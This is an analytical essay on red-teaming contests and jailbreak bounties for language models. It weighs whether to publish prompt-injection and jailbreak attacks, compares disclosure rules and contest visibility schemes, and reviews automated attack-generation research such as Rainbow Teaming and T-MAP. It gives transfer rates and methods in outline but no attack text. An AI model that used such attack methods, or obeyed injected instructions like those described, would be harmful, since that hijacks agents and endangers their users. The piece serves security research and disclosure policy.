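If each person who reads a successful attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing it or passing it to someone who will, the chance that at least one of 50 readers does so is about 5%. It rises to 37% for the 464 people who entered the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and to nearly 100% for the 15,000 on Gray Swan's Discord server. Vetting should also lower the risk from each reader, and a nondisclosure agreement gives the signer something to lose. An organiser with open registration has neither protection, and can't recall an attack once someone has reposted it.

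Contest attacks can also work on models that weren't in the contest. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their sample of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the contest's targets, and 16% worked on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest. Someone with access to all of those attacks could therefore have broken the newer model in the same scenarios about once in every six tries, without writing any new ones.

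These figures probably overstate the danger to finished products. Some vendors normally protect their models with filters that catch attacks, but Dziemian and colleagues asked them to turn these off, so an attack that worked in the contest might have failed against the product. An attack that works in a contest like IPI Black, which targets the agent software that customers use, is more likely to work against the product too.

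### Who gains if attacks are public?

Publishing a contest's attacks would mainly help people who didn't sponsor it, such as other developers, companies that build agents on someone else's model, and academic researchers. The developers who sponsor the contest don't need publication, because the organiser can send them the attacks privately.

Private sharing can leave gaps even between sponsors. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the first Arena were the ones that worked best on other models. But other labs received one of these attacks only if a competitor had also tried it on that lab's own models or on an open-weight model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has an agreement under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other members can share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members actually share.

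Researchers can get some of the benefit without reading the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full set of attacks against a model on request, which would show how often the model fails but not why, and someone designing a defence usually needs to know the reason. Users need less detail than researchers do. CAISI argues that comparisons between models can help people choose one for an agent, and an organiser can publish those comparisons without any attack text.

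Visible attempts would also help beginners learn, and the field may need newcomers. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to red-team the leading models because the work has become more technical. A programme that required security credentials might have turned away the original Arena's best performer, a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's new site runs beginners' challenges between the main competitions, so beginners can learn there without seeing fresh attacks on current products.

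### What organisers have released

Organisers of academic and community contests have usually released far more to the public than Gray Swan did after the Arena.

| Contest | Released to the public | Given to sponsors or governments |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 600,000 prompts | Not established |
| SaTML capture-the-flag, 2024 | More than 137,000 attack conversations | Not established |
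| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | About 208,000 distinct attacks | Not established |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI agent challenge, 2025 | Not established | Attack dataset to the co-sponsoring labs |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, first round | Testing software and 95 attacks | Each lab's share to that lab; everything to UK AISI and CAISI |

The targets explain some of the difference. Competitors in the Arena wrote their entries to break commercial models, while those in the SaTML and LLMail-Inject contests attacked systems set up for the game. Ideas from those two contests may still carry over to real products.

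The 95 public attacks, which worked against the open-weight Qwen3 VL but no closed model, make up about 1% of the Arena's breaks. Dziemian and colleagues also describe their five most reusable templates only in outline, to prevent misuse.

Failing once on every closed model doesn't prove that an attack is harmless to them. An attack that works 10% of the time on each of the contest's nine closed models would have a 39% chance (0.9^9) of failing a single run on all nine. The selection also limits what defenders can learn, because a defence that stops all 95 attacks has stopped only attacks that the closed models had already resisted.

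Publishing jailbreaks for an open-weight model adds little risk, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals anyway. Publishing prompt injections is riskier, because the victim is whoever runs an agent on that model, and the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. In this case the added risk was probably small, because 53% of the whole sample worked on Qwen3 VL and an attacker would hardly have needed the 95 published attacks.

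Companies that pay for biology jailbreaks rely on vetting and nondisclosure agreements, as Gray Swan does in its private arenas.

### The terms of biology bounties

In July 2026 OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. OpenAI (2026) requires people to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. For the round that opened in April, the agreement covers every prompt, model response, finding and communication (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026).

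Anthropic's equivalent pays up to $35,000 and also requires a nondisclosure agreement and an application or invitation, according to the forum post *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause that forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's consent. Companies can also limit entry for reasons other than secrecy. Anthropic made an earlier round invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback, according to its announcement, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

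Both companies treat other flaws more openly. People who find weaknesses in Anthropic's infrastructure and code can publish them after agreeing on the timing with the company. They can also report similar flaws to other companies. OpenAI (2026) runs a public bounty that accepts prompt injections if they work at least half the time. Both programmes exclude ordinary jailbreaks.

| Programme | Top reward | Open to | Publication |
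|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Covered by a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, biology jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants and invited people | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None | Anyone | Allowed once the timing is agreed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biology ones. The company set up the cyber programme after the US government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. But the difference may also be justified. If a jailbreak helps people find holes in software, the software's owners can look for those holes and close them. Hardly anyone except the developer could use a biology jailbreak to protect people.

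### The dispute over opening attack data

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous red-teamer known for jailbreaking new models soon after release, called on Anthropic to release the data it had collected from participants in its 2025 public classifier challenge. He had got about halfway through the challenge's eight levels. According to the show notes for *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview, he also did not take part in a $30,000 bounty.

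A speaker in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) argues that a seasoned attacker who meets a well-guarded model will quickly switch to another, so guarding one company's model does little for real-world safety. He cares more about how fast people discover unknown dangers. If he is right, secrecy slows down volunteers but barely affects attackers. Timm and colleagues' test of public techniques gives him some support, since the same techniques that failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced many universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5.

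But switching to another model only helps an attacker if that model is good enough for the job. Developers worry most about tasks that their strongest model can do and weaker ones can't. Also, an inexperienced attacker who couldn't devise a jailbreak might still be able to paste one, so a searchable log of successful attacks would help them more than it would help an expert.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a limited delay. They propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected company and government body at once, and later help the finder publish. They base it on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports about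 AI systems into the center's process.

The case for a deadline is that developers can ignore a private report. Barton-Cooper writes that in October 2025 he sent SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. People frustrated by the lack of a response may also post or sell their attacks. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, so it evidently takes that possibility seriously.

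Even under this proposal, full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential, and finders could describe their work only at a high level. A contest that followed it could publish families of techniques after a delay, but not the wording most useful to competitors.

A delay also helps only if the developer can use it to fix something. Google says jailbreaks need long-term work and don't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Arena's results are consistent with both views. Attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and still succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. That is a large improvement, but it came with a new model.

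People who want to keep biology jailbreaks private can argue that a single misuse might kill many people, while few outsiders could do anything useful with the text. They can also answer the complaint about "resolved" jailbreaks, because an attack that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model. But then the other company should hear about it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether current agreements allow the finder to tell them.

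Secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust the developer's own assessment. Developers grade biology jailbreaks by criteria they don't publish, and they have an obvious interest in grading them low. The secrecy agreements also put some people off. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

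### When a government is the reader

Officials can also react strongly to a jailbreak. On 12 June 2026, after receiving a report of one, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. In posts collected by Willison (2026), Anthropic describes the technique as narrow and says it revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find.

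Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the model had behaved as it should. The testers had asked it to repair insecure code, then did further work by hand to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. She argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

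The government had lifted the controls by the start of July. Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others (Quartz, 2026). A live feed of successful contest attempts would show officials and journalists hundreds of ungraded jailbreaks. Sponsors might reasonably refuse to pay for that, even if every jailbreak were minor.

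### Harm, repair time and what is already public

The harm from publishing a jailbreak depends on the flaw it exploits, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 100 people would misuse a jailbreak if they had it, and ten of them can find it without help. The table measures access in person-days, the number of people who have the jailbreak multiplied by the days until the developer blocks it.

| Situation | Reported privately | Published at once |
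|---|---|---|
| Developer blocks it in 3 days either way | 30 | 300 |
| Developer ignores private reports for 60 days, but blocks a public jailbreak in 3 | 600 | 300 |
| Nobody can block it for 180 days | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| Nobody can block it for 180 days, and 80 of the 100 already have it | 14,400 | 18,000 |

Publishing at once does better only when the developer can fix the flaw quickly but wouldn't do so without pressure. In this example, the developer would have to leave a private report unaddressed for more than 30 days. A private report with a deadline could beat both options if it led the developer to block the jailbreak within 20 days, for a total of 200. Contest sponsors have paid to find these flaws, so they are presumably less likely to ignore them than a company that receives an unexpected email.

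A person-day of access matters far more when the jailbreak helps someone make a pathogen than when it makes a chatbot swear. If the harm is severe enough, even the small increase in the last row could be unacceptable.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks uses similar considerations. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Graders can raise the final rating if no fix is likely soon. A technique that is already public gets the full score for being easy to obtain, which raises its severity rating. An organiser's decision about whether to display that technique is different, because showing people something they can already find adds little danger.

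The technique may also give attackers a capability that is already publicly available. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating now that every scanner detects it.

Experience with ordinary software supports some disclosure, but it applies only partly to AI. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, but it endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. It gives no figures for either side. Software users have to install patches themselves, so they need to hear about flaws, whereas a company that hosts its own model can block a jailbreak for everyone without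 telling its customers.

The software precedent fits prompt injection better. A business that runs an AI agent can limit which tools the agent may use, or require a person to approve payments, without waiting for a better model. It has to know what kinds of attack work to choose sensible limits, but it seldom needs the exact wording of an attack.

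## Which partial forms of visibility keep most of both benefits?

An organiser can compromise between full secrecy and full openness by showing attempts late, showing them to only some competitors, or showing what kind of attack someone tried without the wording. These compromises can work because working separately matters most at the start, when competitors are choosing what to try, while sharing work matters most later, when there are half-finished attacks to continue.

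### Closed first, then open

MathWorks tried the simplest compromise in its MATLAB contests. In the first six, contestants could see every entry from the start. The remaining 13, from 2004 on, had three stages, as Miu and colleagues explain. On the first day ("darkness"), contestants could submit programs but saw no scores, not even their own. On the second ("twilight"), they saw only how their own entries ranked. From the third day ("daylight"), they could see every entry's code and score.

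A red-teaming contest couldn't copy the first day exactly, because red-teamers need to see the model's replies. The equivalent would be to show each competitor only their own results.

Entries from the hidden stage had almost nothing in common, so competitors in the open "daylight" stage had a wide range of programs to build on. It is unknown whether this led to better or more varied results, because Miu and colleagues analysed only the daylight entries from the later contests and adjusted for the change of rules instead of studying its effect. The other evidence is TopCoder's mixed group, which switched from closed to open after a week and fell between the open and closed groups on most measures.

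Two earlier examples, each with 100 tries in total, give an idea of what might be lost by making attempts visible halfway through a competition. In one, ten competitors work on an attack that needs five improvements. In the other, a model has ten easy weaknesses and ten hard ones, and competitors spend 80% of their tries copying once they can see a successful attack.

| | Closed throughout | Opened halfway | Open throughout |
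|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the five-step attack | 1.6% | 83% | 98% |
| Easy weaknesses found, out of 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Hard weaknesses found, out of 10 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Making earlier attempts visible halfway through the competition keeps most of the help with long attacks and more than half of the advantage in finding hard weaknesses. Making them visible for only the last fifth of the attempts would raise the number of hard weaknesses found to 5.7, but cut the chance of completing the long attack to 40%.

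These figures depend on people working just as hard during the closed phase. If competitors know that everything will become public on day eight, some will wait until then. An organiser therefore has to make the closed phase worth entering, with prizes that winners keep even if others later copy their attempts.

### Regular breaks in contact

Visibility can also be intermittent. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked people in groups of three to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. In some groups, people always saw the other two members' latest routes. In other groups, they saw these routes only every third round, starting with the fourth. In the remaining groups, they never saw them.

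| | Always visible | Every third round | Never visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the group found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Rounds spent close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Chance of improving a route that was close | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

A route counted as close if 22 or 23 of its 25 legs were right and nobody in the group had yet found the best one. People in constant contact often got close but then rarely improved. People working alone were seldom close, but improved more readily when they were. Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of all rounds in which someone improved a close route, which was about 0.5% with constant contact, 0.9% with intermittent contact and 0.6% with none.

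On average, groups in intermittent contact also found routes as good as those of groups in constant contact. Even the person with the best route improved most in the rounds when the others' routes became visible. That person could borrow a correct leg from a worse route, much as a red-teamer might take one useful idea from a failed attack.

The difference between intermittent and constant contact was statistically clear after Bernstein and colleagues adjusted for skill and map difficulty, but the difference between intermittent contact and none was small enough to be chance. Groups with no contact also tried the most routes, which is closer to what an organiser interested in coverage wants. Bernstein and colleagues don't expect the result to hold for tasks in which the number of different solutions matters more than their quality.

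In a second set of trials, people could reload their own best route with one click. They explored less, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route in 38% to 39% of trials. This result is more discouraging for contest organisers, because red-teamers keep their own notes and can always reload their best attack. They can also save other people's attempts, so hiding the log again after a day has little effect on anyone who downloaded it. Competitors will therefore see each other's work intermittently only if the organiser releases new material in batches.

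Competitors also create their own breaks by working for hours without looking at the site. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that contact in the TopCoder experiment may have been closer to intermittent than constant, which could help explain why its open group did so well.

### Separate groups that sometimes meet

An organiser can instead divide competitors into groups, let each group share freely, and allow occasional exchanges between groups. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students in Montpellier. Players combined three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for an imaginary virus. Certain combinations unlocked new ingredients along two paths. After three discoveries on one path, players could go further only by combining the third discovery from each path.

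Each group had six players and 72 trials. In the 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies. In the other 12, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's remedies for the first 36 trials. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials, then returned to their own pair for three.

Half of the fully connected groups reached the end of path A and a third reached the end of path B, but none reached both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached both, and all seven then combined them. If the way groups were connected made no difference, a difference this large would occur in about one in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups did better early on, but on average they had made their best remedy by trial 35 and then stuck with it. By then, one path was so rewarding that starting on the other meant a large loss.

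Derex and Boyd designed the puzzle to need both paths, so it shows what separation can do when the best solution combines two lines of work. In Mason and Watts's task, people could jump to any solution at any time, and Derex and Boyd think this is why well-connected groups did better there. Red teaming is probably somewhere between these two tasks. Anyone can try a new family of attack in the next message, but a sophisticated version takes time to develop, and attacks often combine several families.

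Three of the five partly connected groups that failed did so because all their pairs had taken the same path. Random choice would produce the same number on average, since three pairs choosing at random between two paths all agree a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. Six pairs choosing at random would all agree only 3% of the time. But if each pair had an 80% chance of preferring path A, all six would still agree 26% of the time. Red-teamers arrive with many of the same ideas, so a contest may need more groups than the experiment suggests.

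Simulations support some separation but don't identify a best amount. Cantor, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*, found that fully connected groups took about 65% longer to combine two lines of invention than a partly connected group of the same size. No single pattern of links was best for every group size, and the more structured patterns slowed the spread of the final invention. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, likewise argue for intermediate separation. In a model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the average payoff peaked at an intermediate number of links, but the number of different inventions fell with every increase in links. An organiser who wants a long list of weaknesses should therefore allow less contact than one who wants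 the most serious attack.

### Delayed release

With a rolling delay, the site publishes each attempt a fixed time after someone makes it. No experiment cited here compares delay lengths, but Derex and Boyd's argument about groups suggests how to choose one. Separation preserves variety only if people develop their own ideas faster than other people's ideas reach them, so a two-day delay does little to protect a line of attack that takes a week to develop.

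A long delay before attempts become visible limits how many people can build on each other's work. In a 28-day contest with a seven-day delay, at most four people can add to an attack in turn, on days 1, 8, 15 and 22. With a two-day delay, up to 14 can.

A rolling one-week delay also encourages competitors who fear copying to save their best work for the last week, because anything submitted then stays hidden until the contest is over. Releasing attempts in weekly batches removes some of the reason to wait, because attacks submitted on Monday and Sunday of the same week become visible at the same time. Competitors could still hold work for the final batch unless waiting put them at a disadvantage.

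Delaying publication is of little use in some projects. Boudreau and Lakhani describe how laboratories in the Human Genome Project published their sequence data within 24 hours. The laboratories were sharing the work of sequencing one genome, so they mainly needed to know which parts others had already done.

### Technique families without the text

An organiser could publish a table of technique families, showing how many people have tried each one, the number of attempts and the number of breaks. Competitors could then see which approaches others had neglected, but would still have to write their own attacks. Including the number of breaks matters because popularity figures alone could start a cascade, in which competitors choose a technique because others chose it.

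Labels help less with unfinished attacks, because an attack's details seem to have mattered more than its family in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. A short explanation of what helped or went wrong would be more useful, and an AI model could draft one for each attempt.

Automated red teaming provides some evidence for sharing explanations. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a program that attacks AI agents and keeps the best attack for each of 64 combinations of attack style and type of harm. Before writing a new attack, it analyses why one earlier attack succeeded and why another failed. Its developers compared it with a version that refined each combination separately and another that adapted successful attacks directly. Each method made 300 attacks in each of five settings.

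| | Refining separately | Adapting successful attacks | Analysing successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final attacks that caused the full harmful action | 15.6% | 32.5% | 57.8% |
| Different successful sequences of actions, per setting | 9.2 | 12.8 | 21.8 |
| Overlap in wording (0 to 1) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Adapting successful attacks worked better than refining each attack separately, but it made their wording more alike. The full program worked better still and produced more varied wording. The analysis was only part of the reason, because the program also kept a shared record of which sequences of tool use had worked. It caused the full harmful action 58% of the time with the analysis and about 50% without it. The program also started each new attack from an earlier one, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations of attacks can replace their text.

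Labelling can fail if software sorts attacks by their subject instead of their technique. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar attacks were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Attacks that made the same harmful request by different techniques averaged 0.65, while attacks that used the same technique for different requests averaged only 0.35. The researchers therefore removed the part of the measurement that reflected the request before comparing attacks.

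The number of families also depends on how the attempts are grouped. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) sorted the same 3,139 prompts using two measures of similarity. One measure produced groups that mostly kept to a single topic. The other produced a few large groups of mixed topics when used with one of their two sorting methods. They conclude that the number of groups alone doesn't establish variety. An organiser should have people check the families before publishing them, since competitors will use the list to decide where to look.

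### Failures without successes

Showing failed attempts but hiding successful ones might keep most of both benefits. Competitors could avoid dead ends and build on near-misses, but would have no working attack to copy. In the gem experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues, revealing a poor find did no significant harm, which gives this approach some support. But a promising near-miss may act more like a moderately good find and draw competitors to the same unfinished attack.

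Keeping working attacks out of a log of failures is also difficult. An attack that works half the time will almost certainly fail at least once in five runs, which puts its full text in the log. An attack that fails on the strongest model may work on most of the others. The organiser would have to withhold every failure that closely resembled a break on any model, and check the log again after each new break. Competitors might still notice that a series of increasingly successful attempts had disappeared, and guess why.

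A log of only failed attempts can also make a difficult target look impossible to break. Publishing the number of successful attempts alongside it would correct this without revealing how they worked.

### An archive that pays only for new kinds of break

In an open archive, everyone can read the breaks, but only a new kind of break earns money. An experiment in *PIPETTE* shows why an organiser might pay for variety. Two automated attackers tried to break a small model. One succeeded in 69% of training attempts and the other in 33%. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each attacker's successes, and tested both copies with unfamiliar attacks. The strongest of these worked 47.5% of the time on the copy trained against the more successful attacker, and 27.5% of the time on the other. The researchers attributed part of the gap to the narrow range of attacks the more successful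 attacker had found.

The idea of an archive with empty places to fill comes from evolutionary computing. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to attacks on language models, using a grid of ten types of harm by ten attack styles and keeping the best attack found for each of the 100 cells. At each step, a program took an attack from one cell and rewrote it to fit another, usually one with weak attacks. It discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original. A new attack replaced the cell's current one if it worked better.

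Attacks from one cell helped the program fill others. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version that ignored earlier attacks and one that improved each cell using only its own contents, and both did worse than the full program. Visible breaks can therefore widen a search if people have a reason to use them in new places, and in a contest that reason would have to come from the prizes.

Later researchers have kept the grid or looked for better ways to recognise novelty. *RainbowPlus* (2025) adapts the grid and reports higher success rates with less computation than earlier methods. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), Wang, Xue and colleagues produced different attackers as well as different attacks. Song and colleagues rewarded an attack for using a technique that rival attacks rarely used, and separately for not repeating their wording or format. An attack had to be reasonably effective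 to earn either reward. Their attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many different successful techniques as the best alternative.

PIPETTE breaks attacks into reusable components and rewards a success only if the components already found can't explain it. This rule is harder to satisfy by rewording an old attack. A contest judge could apply a similar test by removing the supposedly new element from an attack and rerunning it several times. If the attack works as often as before, the new element didn't contribute to its success.

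An archive's grid can mislead people. A new kind of attack may fit none of its categories, so an organiser should also pay for breaks that fall outside the grid. An empty cell may mean that nobody has tried it or that there is nothing to find. The program in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) filled only 36 of its 216 cells. Its best attack reached only the score for an ambiguous reply, so even a filled cell may not contain a break. A contest's archive should show the number of attempts in each cell and mark a cell as filled only after a confirmed break.

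### A four-week contest

An organiser could combine several of these arrangements. Suppose 480 competitors are trying to find as many ways as possible to hijack an office assistant with planted instructions, including ways that work on the strongest model. The organiser splits them into six groups of 80, with the same mix of skill in each. Five groups follow the schedule below, and the sixth stays closed throughout for comparison.

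| Days | What competitors can see |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | Their own attempts, with detailed scores from the judges, and from day 4 their own rank |
| 8–14 | Also a table of technique families and targets for their own group, with people, attempts and breaks, but no text |
| 15–21 | Also the full text of their group's attempts from the first two weeks, including failures |
| 22–28 | Also the full text of the other four open groups' attempts from the first three weeks |

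Competitors have the first week to start on their own ideas, and the table then shows them what their group has neglected. In the third week they can continue one another's near-misses, and in the fourth they can combine ideas from groups that have developed separately. The site logs every chat, so competitors can't test attacks in private. If the targets made the text too dangerous to show, the organiser could publish explanations instead.

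Each group has its own $30,000. Of this, $20,000 goes to new kinds of break, with an equal share for each kind. The people who find a kind before its text becomes visible to their group split that share, and anyone who uses it later gets nothing. If a group finds 25 kinds, each is worth $800, and four people who find the same one separately get $200 each. Waiting is risky because a competitor who holds an attack back loses the money if someone else's version appears first.

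Another $7,000 goes to the first people to break targets that were still unbroken on day 15, when building on others' work should help most. The last $3,000 goes to people whose attempts those winners name as useful. The closed group has the same prizes, except that the organiser adds the last $3,000 to the $7,000 for hard targets, because members can name only their own work.

The organiser also needs to notice when competitors begin to herd. One sign is a rising share for the most popular technique family, counting each competitor once per family so that one prolific person can't distort it. If that share is 25% in every group after the first week, the organiser might act when it stays above 40% in an open group for three days while the closed group remains below 30%. Without the closed group, the organiser couldn't tell herding from competitors separately discovering what works.

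The top family's share can miss herding within families. That share differed widely between Tava's three training runs, yet the variety of attacks fell by almost the same amount in all three. The organiser should therefore also track near-identical wording by different people and the number of new kinds of attack per 1,000 attempts. New kinds become rarer as any search goes on, so their rate is meaningful only when compared with the closed group's rate after the same number of attempts.

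The reason for waiting three days is that a single reading isn't enough to act on. In two of Tava's runs, variety rose before it fell, and in one it recovered from 66% to 83% of its original level within two updates before dropping again.

If herding continues, the organiser can postpone the next release or add targets that resist the popular attacks. Updating the models to block those attacks may only delay the herding. In the automated experiments of *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defending model delayed the loss of variety in attacks, but the attacks ended up about as varied as they did without updates.

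### A randomised test

That contest would show whether its schedule was workable, but it couldn't reliably measure the effect of visibility, because five groups would be on one schedule and only one on the other. A reliable test needs several groups, or pools, under each rule.

Suppose an organiser recruits 960 people and deals them into 24 pools of 40, so that every pool has a similar mix of skill. The organiser then randomly assigns six pools to each of four arms:

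- **Closed.** Competitors see only their own attempts and results.
- **Scores only.** They also see a live leaderboard.
- **Labels only.** They also see technique families, with attempts and breaks for each, but no text.
- **Fully open.** They also see the full text and result of every attempt in their pool.

Matching on past activity matters as much as matching on skill. If a few people make most of the attempts, as in the Arena, four or five of them might determine the result of a pool of 40.

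Every pool has the same prizes and the same rule for winning them, unlike TopCoder's groups. The rule could pay a competitor once for each target they break, as in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest. Copied attacks would then earn full payment, which would give competitors in open pools a strong incentive to copy instead of searching for new attacks. If the open pools still found as many kinds of attack as the others, openness would be unlikely to do more harm under a rule that paid copiers less. If they found fewer, the organiser could repeat the test and pay only for new kinds.

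All pools would attack the same versions of the same models, with a fresh conversation for each attempt. The models would have different code names in each pool to discourage friends from sharing tips. The organiser could also compare wording across pools, since near-identical attacks in two closed pools would show how much people share outside the site or take from the same public sources.

The organiser should fix four outcomes in advance:

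- **Time to the first break of each target,** in both attempts and hours. A pool that never breaks a target counts as having lasted the whole contest.
- **Distinct technique families at equal numbers of attempts.** People who don't know which arm an attack came from sort it into a family, and the organiser then compares the pools by rarefaction.
- **Participation,** as the share of all assigned people who make at least one attempt, and the hours they spend. Leaving out those who never start would hide any discouraging effect.
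- **Breaks on the hardest targets.** A pilot contest should identify these beforehand, because choosing them from the main results would let one arm's luck decide which targets count as hard.

The units of this experiment are pools rather than people. In an open pool of 40, one good attack on the second day can raise the other 39 people's scores, so the 40 scores are not independent. A standard correction divides the number of people by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of a pool and r is the correlation between results in the same pool. With m = 40 and r = 0.2, the divisor is 8.8, so the 240 people in an arm provide about as much evidence as 27 independent people. Each pool produces only one figure for the time of the first break or the number of families found, however many people it contains.

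TopCoder's experiment had only one pool per arm, and even three per arm would be too few. Six pools can be divided into two sets of three in only 20 ways, so if visibility had no effect, every open pool would still outperform every closed one, or the reverse, 10% of the time. With six pools per arm, there are 924 ways, and that chance falls to about 0.2%.

With six pools per arm, the test would reliably detect only large effects. If the number of families typically varies by three between pools under the same rule, two arms would have to differ by five or six families for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Adding pools would help more than enlarging them, although a pool that is too small might have nobody worth copying.

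At $5,000 per pool, the prizes would total $120,000. That is less than Gray Swan offered in its 2025 agent contest, which attracted about twice as many people as this test would need.
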